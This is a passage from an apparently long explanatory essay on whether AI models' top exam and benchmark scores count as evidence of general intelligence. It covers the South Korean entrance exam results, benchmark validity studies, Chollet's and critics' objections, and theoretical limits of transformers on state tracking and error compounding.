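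Developers may have trained the models on the older questions, so Ku compared scores on the old and new questions. A model that relied on memory should do better on the old ones. The large models' scores differed by at most 2.8 points, and the model with that gap, Kimi K2 Thinking, did better on the new test. This rules out a large effect from memory but not a small one, since each question on the new test is worth 1.3 points.

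Ku also switched off the thinking phase in the two models that allow it. On the older questions, GPT-5's errors rose from about 12 to 47 and Claude Opus 4's from about 22 to 48. Working through a question in text evidently helps, though both models still got more than 95% right without the thinking phase, perhaps partly because they could reason in the answer itself.

Two much smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning wrote chains of thought in the same style but scored below 64%. In one question, an argument about playing cards and paper currency worked only if the cards were made of paper. R1 identified that assumption. One of the small models chose a statement about whether playing cards were available in Massachusetts before 1690, so it had learned to write like R1 without learning to find the missing assumption.

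### Full marks on the South Korean entrance exam

South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test covers Korean, mathematics, English, Korean history and electives in science and social studies. A computer science student at Soonchunhyang University tested a range of models on the 19 November 2026 exam as soon as the questions and answers were public. *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026), published by the technology site ZDNet Korea a day after the exam, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 450 out of 450, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 449.3.

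The student gave the models no search engine or calculator. He typed in the text and attached diagrams as images. Candidates choose their electives, but each model took all of them, including 17 subjects in science and social studies, and the student averaged the results. Full marks therefore mean no mistakes in any subject. No developer could have trained on the questions in the time available. The test was unofficial, though, and the models' reasoning settings differed.

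Scores on this exam rose very quickly. The first three rows below come from *3년 전 수능, AI로 의대 합격?* (2026), a fact-check by the Korean news site 오마이뉴스, and the last comes from 이.

| Exam held | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-4 | 48% in Korean, 48% in mathematics |
| November 2023 | GPT-4o | 66.1% overall |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.5 | 446.5 out of 450 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 450 out of 450 |

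Models may have seen some of the older exams in training. The Korea Times' *GPT-6 Astra aces Korean college entrance exam* (2026) reports a perfect score on the November 2025 exam, but the model was tested ten months after the exam, so prior exposure was possible. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk in *2026 대학수학능력시험 수학 영역에서의 대규모 언어 모델 평가* by digitising the same exam's mathematics questions within two hours of their release. Only one of 24 models, GPT-5 Codex, scored 100, and only with text input and Korean prompts.

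Results also vary between runs and versions. When the broadcaster SBS tried the November 2026 exam too, Gemini Neon missed two English questions (정, *10분 만에 푼 국영수 '만점'…"지금의 수능, 더는 안돼*). In The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Claude Opus 5.5 got all 74 English reading and mathematics questions right, using Python to check two of them, while the free version of ChatGPT got only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions right.

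### What has to be true for the argument to work

General intelligence has to explain the scores better than anything else does. One way to make this precise is to write $G$ for "the system is generally intelligent" and $E$ for "it gets top marks":

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(\text{not } G \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)}$$

How strongly top marks support general intelligence depends on how likely they are with it and without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of general intelligence start even and that a test-taker who has it gets top marks 90% of the time. If a person without it would get them 1% of the time, top marks raise the odds to 90 to 1. If a machine without it would get them 45% of the time, because it has other ways of succeeding, the odds rise only to 2 to 1. So the same marks can reasonably count for less when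 a machine gets them. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar point on Daily Nous, adding that a big enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test.

New exams lower that 45% figure, because a model can't have stored answers to their exact questions. It could still have had long practice on similar questions, or pick up clues from the exam itself. 장 tested whether a model could use such clues by photographing one page of the November 2025 Korean paper, which had four literature questions but not the passages they were about. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all four correctly without web search. Each question had five options, so the chance of guessing all four correctly was 1 in 625.

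The model's explanations show that it used clues from other questions. It ruled out an option saying that some persimmons were fully ripe, because an option in another question called them deep green. It marked three of its four answers as low in confidence. The exam may have been in its training data, so memory could have helped. Using such clues is also a kind of reasoning, but it differs from understanding a poem, which the questions were supposed to test.

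The argument also requires exams to cover enough of what people can do. We can infer a lot about a person's abilities from a few exams, because someone who does well on one demanding test usually does well on others. Ku notes that the LSAT is the best single predictor of first-year law school grades. Models may not follow the same pattern. LG's K-EXAONE 2.5 got full marks in mathematics and 98 out of 100 in Korean on the November 2026 exam, but only 70.7 out of 100 in science and social studies. Correlations between benchmarks can help to settle whether skills go together in models as they do in people.

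*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores can't show that a system meets all the requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test them all. Chen and colleagues' own definition includes practical reasoning and creative work, which the LSAT and the Korean exam hardly test. Tokyo and Kyoto's written papers come closer because candidates have to construct an answer, but the examiners still choose the questions.

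## The case that exams measure performance and not general reasoning

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam, says that high accuracy on the exam "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". It describes the exam as a test of structured academic problems rather than open-ended research or creative work.

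Critics of the argument that Chen and colleagues make usually accept the scores. They dispute what follows from them.

### What a bar exam tells you about a lawyer

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that its users think it measures. The idea comes from psychology, and Cronbach and Meehl gave the classic account in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1955. It matters for abilities that nobody can measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that no definite measure exists for the abstract abilities that AI benchmarks are supposed to capture.

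In most American states, people must pass the bar exam to practise law. The exam tests legal knowledge that most adults lack. Because it is written, it can't show whether a candidate can calm a frightened client, or remember in March what the client said in January. Employers still expect someone who passes to do both, because nearly every adult can to some extent. A language model that passes may or may not have these abilities.

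Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, use the bar exam to argue that benchmarks measure performance on tasks and not intelligence. They say that treating a high score as evidence that a machine has become more human-like is a category error, like concluding that a calculator understands mathematics. They also argue that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, because people learn continuously and have needs, goals and bodies, while a language model has only patterns from text. Finally, they argue that developers optimise their models for leaderboards, which amounts to cramming. The best score they listed was 38.3%, but none of their arguments depends on the scores being low.

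The bar exam example assumes that the exam predicts how good a lawyer someone will be. *Putting the Bar to the Test* checked this in Nevada by combining bar results with a survey of newly admitted lawyers and ratings from supervisors, peers and judges. Scores on both the essays and the standardised multistate part had little relationship with the ratings, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does bar exam performance predict subsequent success as a lawyer?* (2024). The study covered admitted lawyers, so it can't show how people who failed would have done. It does suggest that the exam misses much of what makes a good lawyer, which is a problem for the exam but fits Riemer and Peter's main point.

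They go too far, though, when they write that for AI the test "measures only performance on the test itself". Researchers can check this claim. A calculator can only do arithmetic, but models that pass law exams also pass exams in medicine and history. If scores on different tests rise and fall together, each test measures something beyond performance on that test, though researchers would still have to find out what.

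### How well benchmarks measure what they name

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* to see how well their makers had justified them. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts matched their keywords. A language model screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. From these, 29 experts selected the 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

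| What the benchmark's paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared results with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers also judged nearly half of the definitions to be contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

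Their worked example is GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 set of grade-school word problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but they think contamination, meaning that models saw the questions in training, has probably raised scores over time. They would have liked an analysis of the models' errors, and more clarity when people extend the result to claims about "logical reasoning". They also mention a school competition that bans calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score there wouldn't be evidence of how well a model handles large numbers.

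When two reviewers rated the same paper for the review, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the review's coverage ends before Humanity's Last Exam appeared. A benchmark with no justification can also still be valid. *The Benchmark Trap* cites the same review and concludes that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless", but the review's numbers don't support so strong a conclusion.

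Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested benchmarks directly by running 53 models on 56 of them. They argued that two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models in much the same order, and should agree less with benchmarks of something else. Seventeen of the benchmarks covered abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and the rest covered safety. They dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems.

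Reasoning and knowledge turned out to be hard to tell apart. For a closer look, the researchers used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

They fitted this statistical model twice for each pair of benchmarks, once with a single ability per language model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. Then they compared how well the two versions predicted answers they had held back, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the prediction by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. By this measure, two reasoning tests had no more in common with each other than with tests of knowledge.

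In a subset of the benchmarks, the answer format (multiple choice, exact short answer, or free text marked by a language model) was about twice as strong a predictor of which benchmarks would rank models alike as the ability they were supposed to measure. Some benchmarks also seem to be mislabeled. In one test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on this test correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

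This result could support either side. Critics can say that a "reasoning" score doesn't measure reasoning in particular. But people's scores on different mental tests are also correlated, and psychologists treat this as evidence of a general factor in intelligence. Desai and colleagues didn't separate out models' overall ability, so their results are compatible with a general factor in models too.

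Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives a reason to doubt the parallel with people. Kearns applied the psychologists' method to a large set of benchmark results and found a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. Bigger models do better at nearly everything, and people have nothing equivalent to a parameter count. But bigger models could do better because they are more generally able, and correlations between benchmarks can't settle whether that is the reason. Desai and colleagues also used only benchmarks made up of single exchanges that software can mark, so their results can't show whether the shared ability extends to work that looks nothing like an exam.

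### Skill that training can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), published before today's models existed, offers critics a way to explain high exam scores without general intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that developers can give a system skill at any task by building in knowledge of the task or by training it on enough data.

A program could answer multiplication problems by looking up stored answers. There are 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another. With half of the answers stored, the program would score about 50% on a two-digit test, and with all of them it would score 100%. The extra data would double its score without improving its ability to multiply, and it still couldn't multiply three-digit numbers. Chollet's own example is a slightly more capable table that finds the stored case most similar to the new one, so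 it can handle small variations, and with unlimited data it could master any video game.

Skill at chess is evidence of general learning ability in a person but not in a machine. A person who plays well must have learned the game, and the ability that let her learn it would let her learn many other things. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could not learn other tasks. Chollet concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence in a machine, unless the task is to learn a wide range of new tasks.

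His more recent case was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people well below champion level took only days to find strategies that beat it reliably. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. In the formal version, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program" for each task, and the test applies to the program. In his neural network example, the training algorithm is the system and the trained network is the program.

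By that reading, a language model taking an exam is a skill program, and its score measures what it acquired in training. That training was inefficient. Someone who read 300 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 50 years would get through about 2.6 billion words. The training text for GPT-6 Astra exceeds 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 7.5 trillion words, nearly 3,000 times as much. The comparison is crude because people also learn by seeing and doing, and no reader covers every subject.

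A language model can itself learn a new rule from a few examples in its prompt. An exam score mixes what the model learned in training with what it works out during the test. Chollet argues that a test should control for what the model learned in training.

Developers' incentives make it harder to infer general ability from exam scores. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a strong score indicates broader ability only if the model hasn't trained on the benchmark and has learned the intended concepts rather than patterns that happen to go with right answers. *Defining Intelligence*, which compares AI testing with the testing of people, similarly finds more evidence of "artificial achievement" than of artificial intelligence.

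Models got full marks on South Korea's November 2026 entrance exam within a day of its release, so nobody had optimised them for that test. Riemer and Peter's claim that optimising a model "just means getting better at the specific test" therefore no longer fits the evidence. Critics can more plausibly say that developers trained the models for exams in general, but they would then have to accept that the skill carries over to new questions in many subjects.

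Chollet's definition may be so closely tied to one kind of abstract puzzle that the test measures aptitude for those puzzles, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* objects. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. He also accepts that performance is the right thing to measure when only the task matters. For example, someone who needs a contract checked has little reason to care how many contracts the model was trained on.

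### The same answer from a different process

In March 2026 Nature published *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a short reply to Chen and colleagues. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, is by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models.

Their central claim is that benchmark success, even across many tasks, does not entail general intelligence. Benchmarks isolate narrow abilities and remove the context in which people use them. They add that people can game benchmarks, and give the example of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. They accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term AGI, which originally meant robust and flexible competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones.

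Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence is the best explanation for the high scores, so they can accept that the scores don't guarantee it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the birds could reason flexibly. This reply works well against an argument from one test, but less well against an argument from breadth, since the pigeons had one skill and the models pass exams in dozens of subjects.

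Researchers asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings. An exam that marks only final answers would miss this difference. However, the experiment shows that models handle uncertainty badly, which is a narrower fault than lacking general intelligence.

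Skeptics also cite economic evidence, such as an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This forecast depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what the models can do.

### Which results would refute the case

A critic who answers every new success with "it's only good at exams" should be able to say which result would change the verdict. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another letter to Nature, argues that token prediction already sufficiently explains what language models do, and that evidence of AGI would have to be behaviour this mechanism can't fully account for. But everything a program does comes from its mechanism, so no test result could qualify. Neurons produce everything people say, and that doesn't show that people aren't thinking. Riemer and Peter's claim that language models have "nothing underneath" the language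 has the same problem unless they say what would reveal something underneath.

Chollet's version of the argument can be refuted, and part of it has been. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind his ARC-AGI puzzles, ties its definition of AGI to the gap between what is easy for people and what is hard for AI. If nobody could find tasks in that gap any more, the argument would fail. ARC Prize called the original puzzles "impossible for modern AI" when the best score was 34%. Reasoning models have since scored far higher, and in early 2025 Chollet accepted that some AI systems had a small amount of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on stored knowledge.

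Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, uses a similar test. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports his complaint that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while AI still can't drive everywhere without human help after billions of hours of data. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training. This is a fair point, and it shows how much a measure of learning efficiency depends on what counts as practice.

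LeCun was responding to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude completed in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that people had for decades named this result as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But most of those people were worried about AI, and sceptics had not agreed that the result would show they were wrong.

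Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI. Alpöge guided the work for months, and the pair relied on Lean, a proof-checking language, and its library of over two million lines of mathematics. Few other fields have similar tools. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory. That comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and passes law exams. His point about Lean is stronger, because reinforcement learning works best where a machine can check the answers.

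Marcus's objections have changed with the results. Earlier in 2026, he and his co-authors discounted AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems were obscure. The Riemann hypothesis is not obscure, so that objection doesn't apply to it. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Marcus wrote that OpenAI's new system could be a real step toward AGI or a trick that works only in mathematics, and that outsiders couldn't tell which without knowing its architecture, training and failure rate.

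The clearest commitment is a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. A panel of judges will decide. The tasks can't go to ten completely separate systems, and none of them is an exam:

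- Four are things one might expect of ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours.
- Two require expert ability: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays, Nobel-level discoveries, and translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

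To reach eight, AI has to succeed on at least two of the last four. A system that matched ordinary adults on the first group and experts on the second would score only six and lose the bet, although it would meet much of the definition that Chen and colleagues use.

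## Whether the transformer design rules out reliable logic

Some critics give exam scores little weight because they think a transformer's design prevents it from doing logic reliably. They argue that high scores must therefore come from something else, such as memory or familiar patterns. If they are right, no future exam result could show that a transformer does logic reliably.

### The objection

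A transformer does the same amount of arithmetic for a hard question as for an easy one of the same length. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, counted the operations in a small Llama model from Meta. Every 17-token prompt took 109,243,372,873 operations, whether it asked about renewable energy or posed an equation. A prompt of $N$ tokens takes roughly $N^2 d$ operations, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. They conclude that a language model can't correctly do a task that needs more operations than the model performs on the prompt, or check another model's answer to it. To confirm by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, for example, a model would have to compare it with about 60 quadrillion others.

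The network also has no part that enforces rules. A proof checker such as Lean rejects any invalid step. Training can make invalid continuations unlikely in a transformer, but the model always gives them some probability. Gary Marcus has long proposed combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to explicit facts. In 2023 he and Douglas Lenat suggested that language models could learn from Cyc, Lenat's decades-long project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that software can reason with.

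Yann LeCun's argument is about length. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the formula from his slides. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and the errors are independent, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

A model that gets 99.9% of steps right would complete 1,000 steps without error about 37% of the time and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts.

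The best-known experiments behind the objection are in *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether models can combine simple steps they have learned. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on the problem sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every intermediate step. The models did better on problems whose sub-calculations appeared more often in the training data. On one kind of multiplication, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match fragments of solutions they have seen instead of learning the procedure.

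These experiments used models from 2023, before developers trained models to write long chains of thought. Dziri and colleagues also point out that transformers can, in theory, express all the tasks they tested. So a failure is a limit of the design only if no setting of the parameters would make a transformer do the task. A model could also fail because training doesn't find a setting that works, or because it has learned the procedure but makes a mistake somewhere in a long run.

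### Why counting operations isn't enough

Sikka and Sikka's theorem covers prompts of $N$ tokens that contain a task of complexity $n^3$ or higher, where $n < N$. They say a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" on such prompts.

This argument can't be right as stated. Multiplying two 3-by-3 matrices takes 27 multiplications, and the small Llama model does more than 100 billion operations on a short prompt. The argument also fails for large matrices. Two $n$-by-$n$ matrices contain $2n^2$ numbers, so a prompt that lists them has at least about $2n^2$ tokens. With $N$ tokens in the prompt, the model's $N^2$ is then at least about $4n^4$, more than the $n^3$ operations the multiplication takes.

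The bigger problem is that $N^2 d$ covers only the computation needed to read the prompt and produce one token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before its answer makes 10,000 passes through the network. Sikka and Sikka say their intuition is that reasoning models don't escape the limit, because each pass has the same limited complexity and the token allowance is far too small for many tasks. They cite Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, which found that reasoning models collapse on long puzzles. The allowance is too small for comparing 60 quadrillion routes one by one, but a person couldn't do that either. The limit on each pass doesn't by itself rule out long calculations, because they can consist entirely of easy steps.

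What a single pass really lacks is room for steps that have to happen one after another.

### Five cups

Put five cups in a row, labelled A to E, and keep swapping the cups in two positions:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| positions 2 and 3 | C E B D A |

Cup A ends up in position 5. If you make the first two swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in position 2, so you can't just count how often each swap occurs.

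Tracking two cups only requires knowing whether the number of swaps is odd, and a transformer can count swaps in parallel by letting attention average over all of them at once. With three or four cups the order of the swaps matters, but the problem can still be broken down into a few counting problems, each using the results of the one before. With five cups it can't. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) proves that, if a standard conjecture holds, an idealised transformer that answers immediately can solve exactly the problems that break down in this way. Some fixed transformer of this kind could therefore track four cups through any number of swaps, but none could track five.

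A single pass through a transformer amounts to a circuit with a fixed number of layers, in which each gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. The five-cup problem is among the hardest in another class, NC¹, whose circuits can get deeper as the input gets longer. Nearly all theorists believe the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it's still open whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

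A network could work out the result of a series of swaps by combining the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then combining the results in pairs until only one is left. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out of layers, unless there's a shortcut that nobody knows of. But if each layer could do one round, 30 layers would be enough for a billion swaps. The theorem therefore can't explain why a large model fails on two or three swaps.

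A model that writes down the order after each swap avoids the problem. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 easy steps. The table above is such a chain of thought. Computer code that swaps the values of variables poses the same kind of problem and, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), so does following some chess notations.

### What chains of different lengths add

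Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the length of the chain affects what a transformer can compute. A transformer that writes $t$ intermediate tokens can compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute in $t$ steps. It can't compute more than a Turing machine can with about $t$ cells of memory, or more than one can in slightly over $t^2 + n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the input.

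| Length of the chain | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰, so not five cups if the conjecture holds |
| Grows with the logarithm of $n$ | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to $n$ | Five cups, and anything else that a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| Proportional to a power of $n$, such as $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

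The last row includes multiplying matrices, one of Sikka and Sikka's examples of what a language model can't do.

The proofs assume that the numbers inside the network gain digits slowly as the text gets longer, enough to store a position in it. The results about what a transformer *can* do also assume that attention gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the rest, that each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself, and that the network rescales its vectors in a slightly generalised way. Merrill and Sabharwal also chose the parameters by hand. The idealised attention may not be essential, since Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax attention with an unlimited chain can simulate any Turing machine.

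Nobody can build the machine in the theorem, because real models have fixed precision and a limited context window, the amount of text they can take in at once. Ordinary computers also fall short of their theoretical versions, because their memory is finite. The practical difficulty is that a polynomial number of passes can still be enormous, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running that many through a large model is probably infeasible.

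The chain also has to contain real intermediate steps. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that replacing a transformer's chain with filler lowers its accuracy to what a few passes could achieve, however it was trained. They tested this with small transformers, most with four layers, on a version of the five-cup problem with 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that had learned to write a chain solved the problem at every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain before the final answer. Erasing the chains of larger open models lowered their accuracy on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points, so they too depend on what they write.

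These results show that no transformer can always give the right answer immediately, but one could still reason correctly by writing out intermediate steps. Training has produced four-layer models that do this, at least for a small, well-defined task.

### What training finds

A proof that suitable parameters exist does not show how to find them. Petty and colleagues built StateBench, a benchmark in which the model has to track variables through a long series of changes. It has four levels of difficulty, and at the hardest, variables swap values. They trained transformers with 275 million parameters to give the final state directly on sequences of 8 to 256 changes, then tested them on up to 64,000. At the two easiest levels, the transformers did well at the training lengths but got worse on longer sequences, some immediately and others at about ten times the training length. At the hardest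 level, they didn't fully learn even the training lengths.

A different design didn't solve this by itself. Olmo Hybrid combines attention with recurrent layers, which update a running memory at each token. In theory, such layers can track five cups in a single pass through the text, but ordinary training on text didn't teach a 7-billion-parameter version to do so. When Petty and colleagues tested it, it scored at chance on the hardest level at every length, as did the ordinary transformer they compared it with.

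Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, found a similar gap at very short lengths. Lee asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, for the result of two successive rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, it got 3 out of 100 right, usually because it gave the latest rearrangement as the answer. When it could write intermediate steps, it got 96 right. Two rearrangements are far too few for the circuit theorem to matter, so the failures are evidence about what the model learned to do, not about the limits of its design.

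Theorists have begun to study training too. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives conditions under which a transformer learns a procedure that also works on longer problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives a similar result for reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, but the result depends on having the right data. That matches Dziri and colleagues' finding that more practice on multiplication didn't produce a general method, though training that rewarded long, correct solutions might have.

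### A thousand swaps without a mistake

The compounding argument is about a model that already knows the procedure. Lee tested the argument with a version of the cup problem, a story about five people who keep swapping rooms. Each document had up to 1,000 swaps, and the model had to name everyone's final room. Lee told the models not to run code or use tools.

With 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five documents right. GPT-6.2 Sol and a version of Gemini 4 got four, Grok 4.7 got one, and four other models got none. A model that averaged one uncorrected mistake per thousand swaps would get all five right less than 1% of the time, so the best models are considerably more accurate than that. But five documents is a small sample, and in one of them everyone ended up back in the room where they started, so a model could get it right by answering that nobody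 had moved.

The successful models needed to write a lot of text. Sonnet 5.5 wrote a median of 27,661 reasoning tokens for 1,000 swaps, or about 28 per swap, which is enough to write out the rooms after each one. These results are evidence about transformers only if the models are transformers of some kind, as is usually assumed.

Errors did compound for weaker models. With written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B got every sequence of 8, 16 or 32 rearrangements right. It succeeded in 23 of 25 runs at 64 rearrangements, 6 of 8 at 128, and only 1 of 4 at 256. The implied error rate per step rose from about 0.1% at 64 to 0.2% at 128 and 0.5% at 256. LeCun's formula assumes a constant rate, so it may have been too optimistic for this model, although the longest tests had very few runs.

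Leading models also struggled on StateBench. Petty and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and all four fell to chance on the two hardest levels once the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Lee's own tests on the benchmark suggest that Opus 5.5 failed because it ran out of output space, while GPT-6 Sol made mistakes. At the second-hardest level, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens, Opus 5.5 ran out of space on 13 of 30 problems and got the other 17 right. GPT-6 Sol finished 28 problems but got only one right. With four times the token limit and more reasoning effort, it got 4 of 30 right.

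### Catching mistakes

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent and that an error can never be undone. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether those assumptions fit the systems people run. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model can write a wrong answer, notice it and correct it, so the chance of being wrong can go down as the text gets longer.

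Dziri and colleagues' own mathematics shows how much this matters. They considered a procedure in which each step has a probability $e$ of going wrong, and a model that has gone wrong has a probability $c$ of getting back to the right state at the next step. Over a long run, the probability of being right approaches at most

$$\frac{c}{c+e}$$

The argument assumes that $c$, the chance per step of recovering from an earlier mistake, is tiny because a model would recover only by luck. The probability of a correct answer then falls almost to zero as the chain of steps grows. But a model that checks its work can have a much larger $c$. If it makes a mistake on one step in a thousand and has a 5% chance per step of catching and repairing it, the probability levels off at 0.05 / 0.051, or about 98%, however long the chain is.

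Reasoning models are better at correcting their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this ability and found that DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 56.7%, while the reasoning model R1 scored 90.8%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised DeepSeek-V3's score to 90.2%, so it could evidently correct the mistakes but often didn't check for them. Reinforcement learning seems to have made checking a habit in reasoning models. However, when *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning, every model except R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

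Some mistakes are also much easier to notice than others. A model that solves an equation can check its answer by putting it back into the equation. In the cup problem, a wrong order looks as plausible as the right one, and every later line follows correctly from it, so the model can catch the mistake only by redoing that part. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found this pattern in models' chains of thought. Models mostly corrected themselves after an obvious error, such as a contradiction or a failed check. When nothing looked wrong, the reasoning usually went wrong without being corrected. Reasoning models sometimes went back over a step without such a signal, which ordinary models hardly ever did.

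*Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) found that numerical error on Bellman–Ford, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can increase exponentially with the number of steps.

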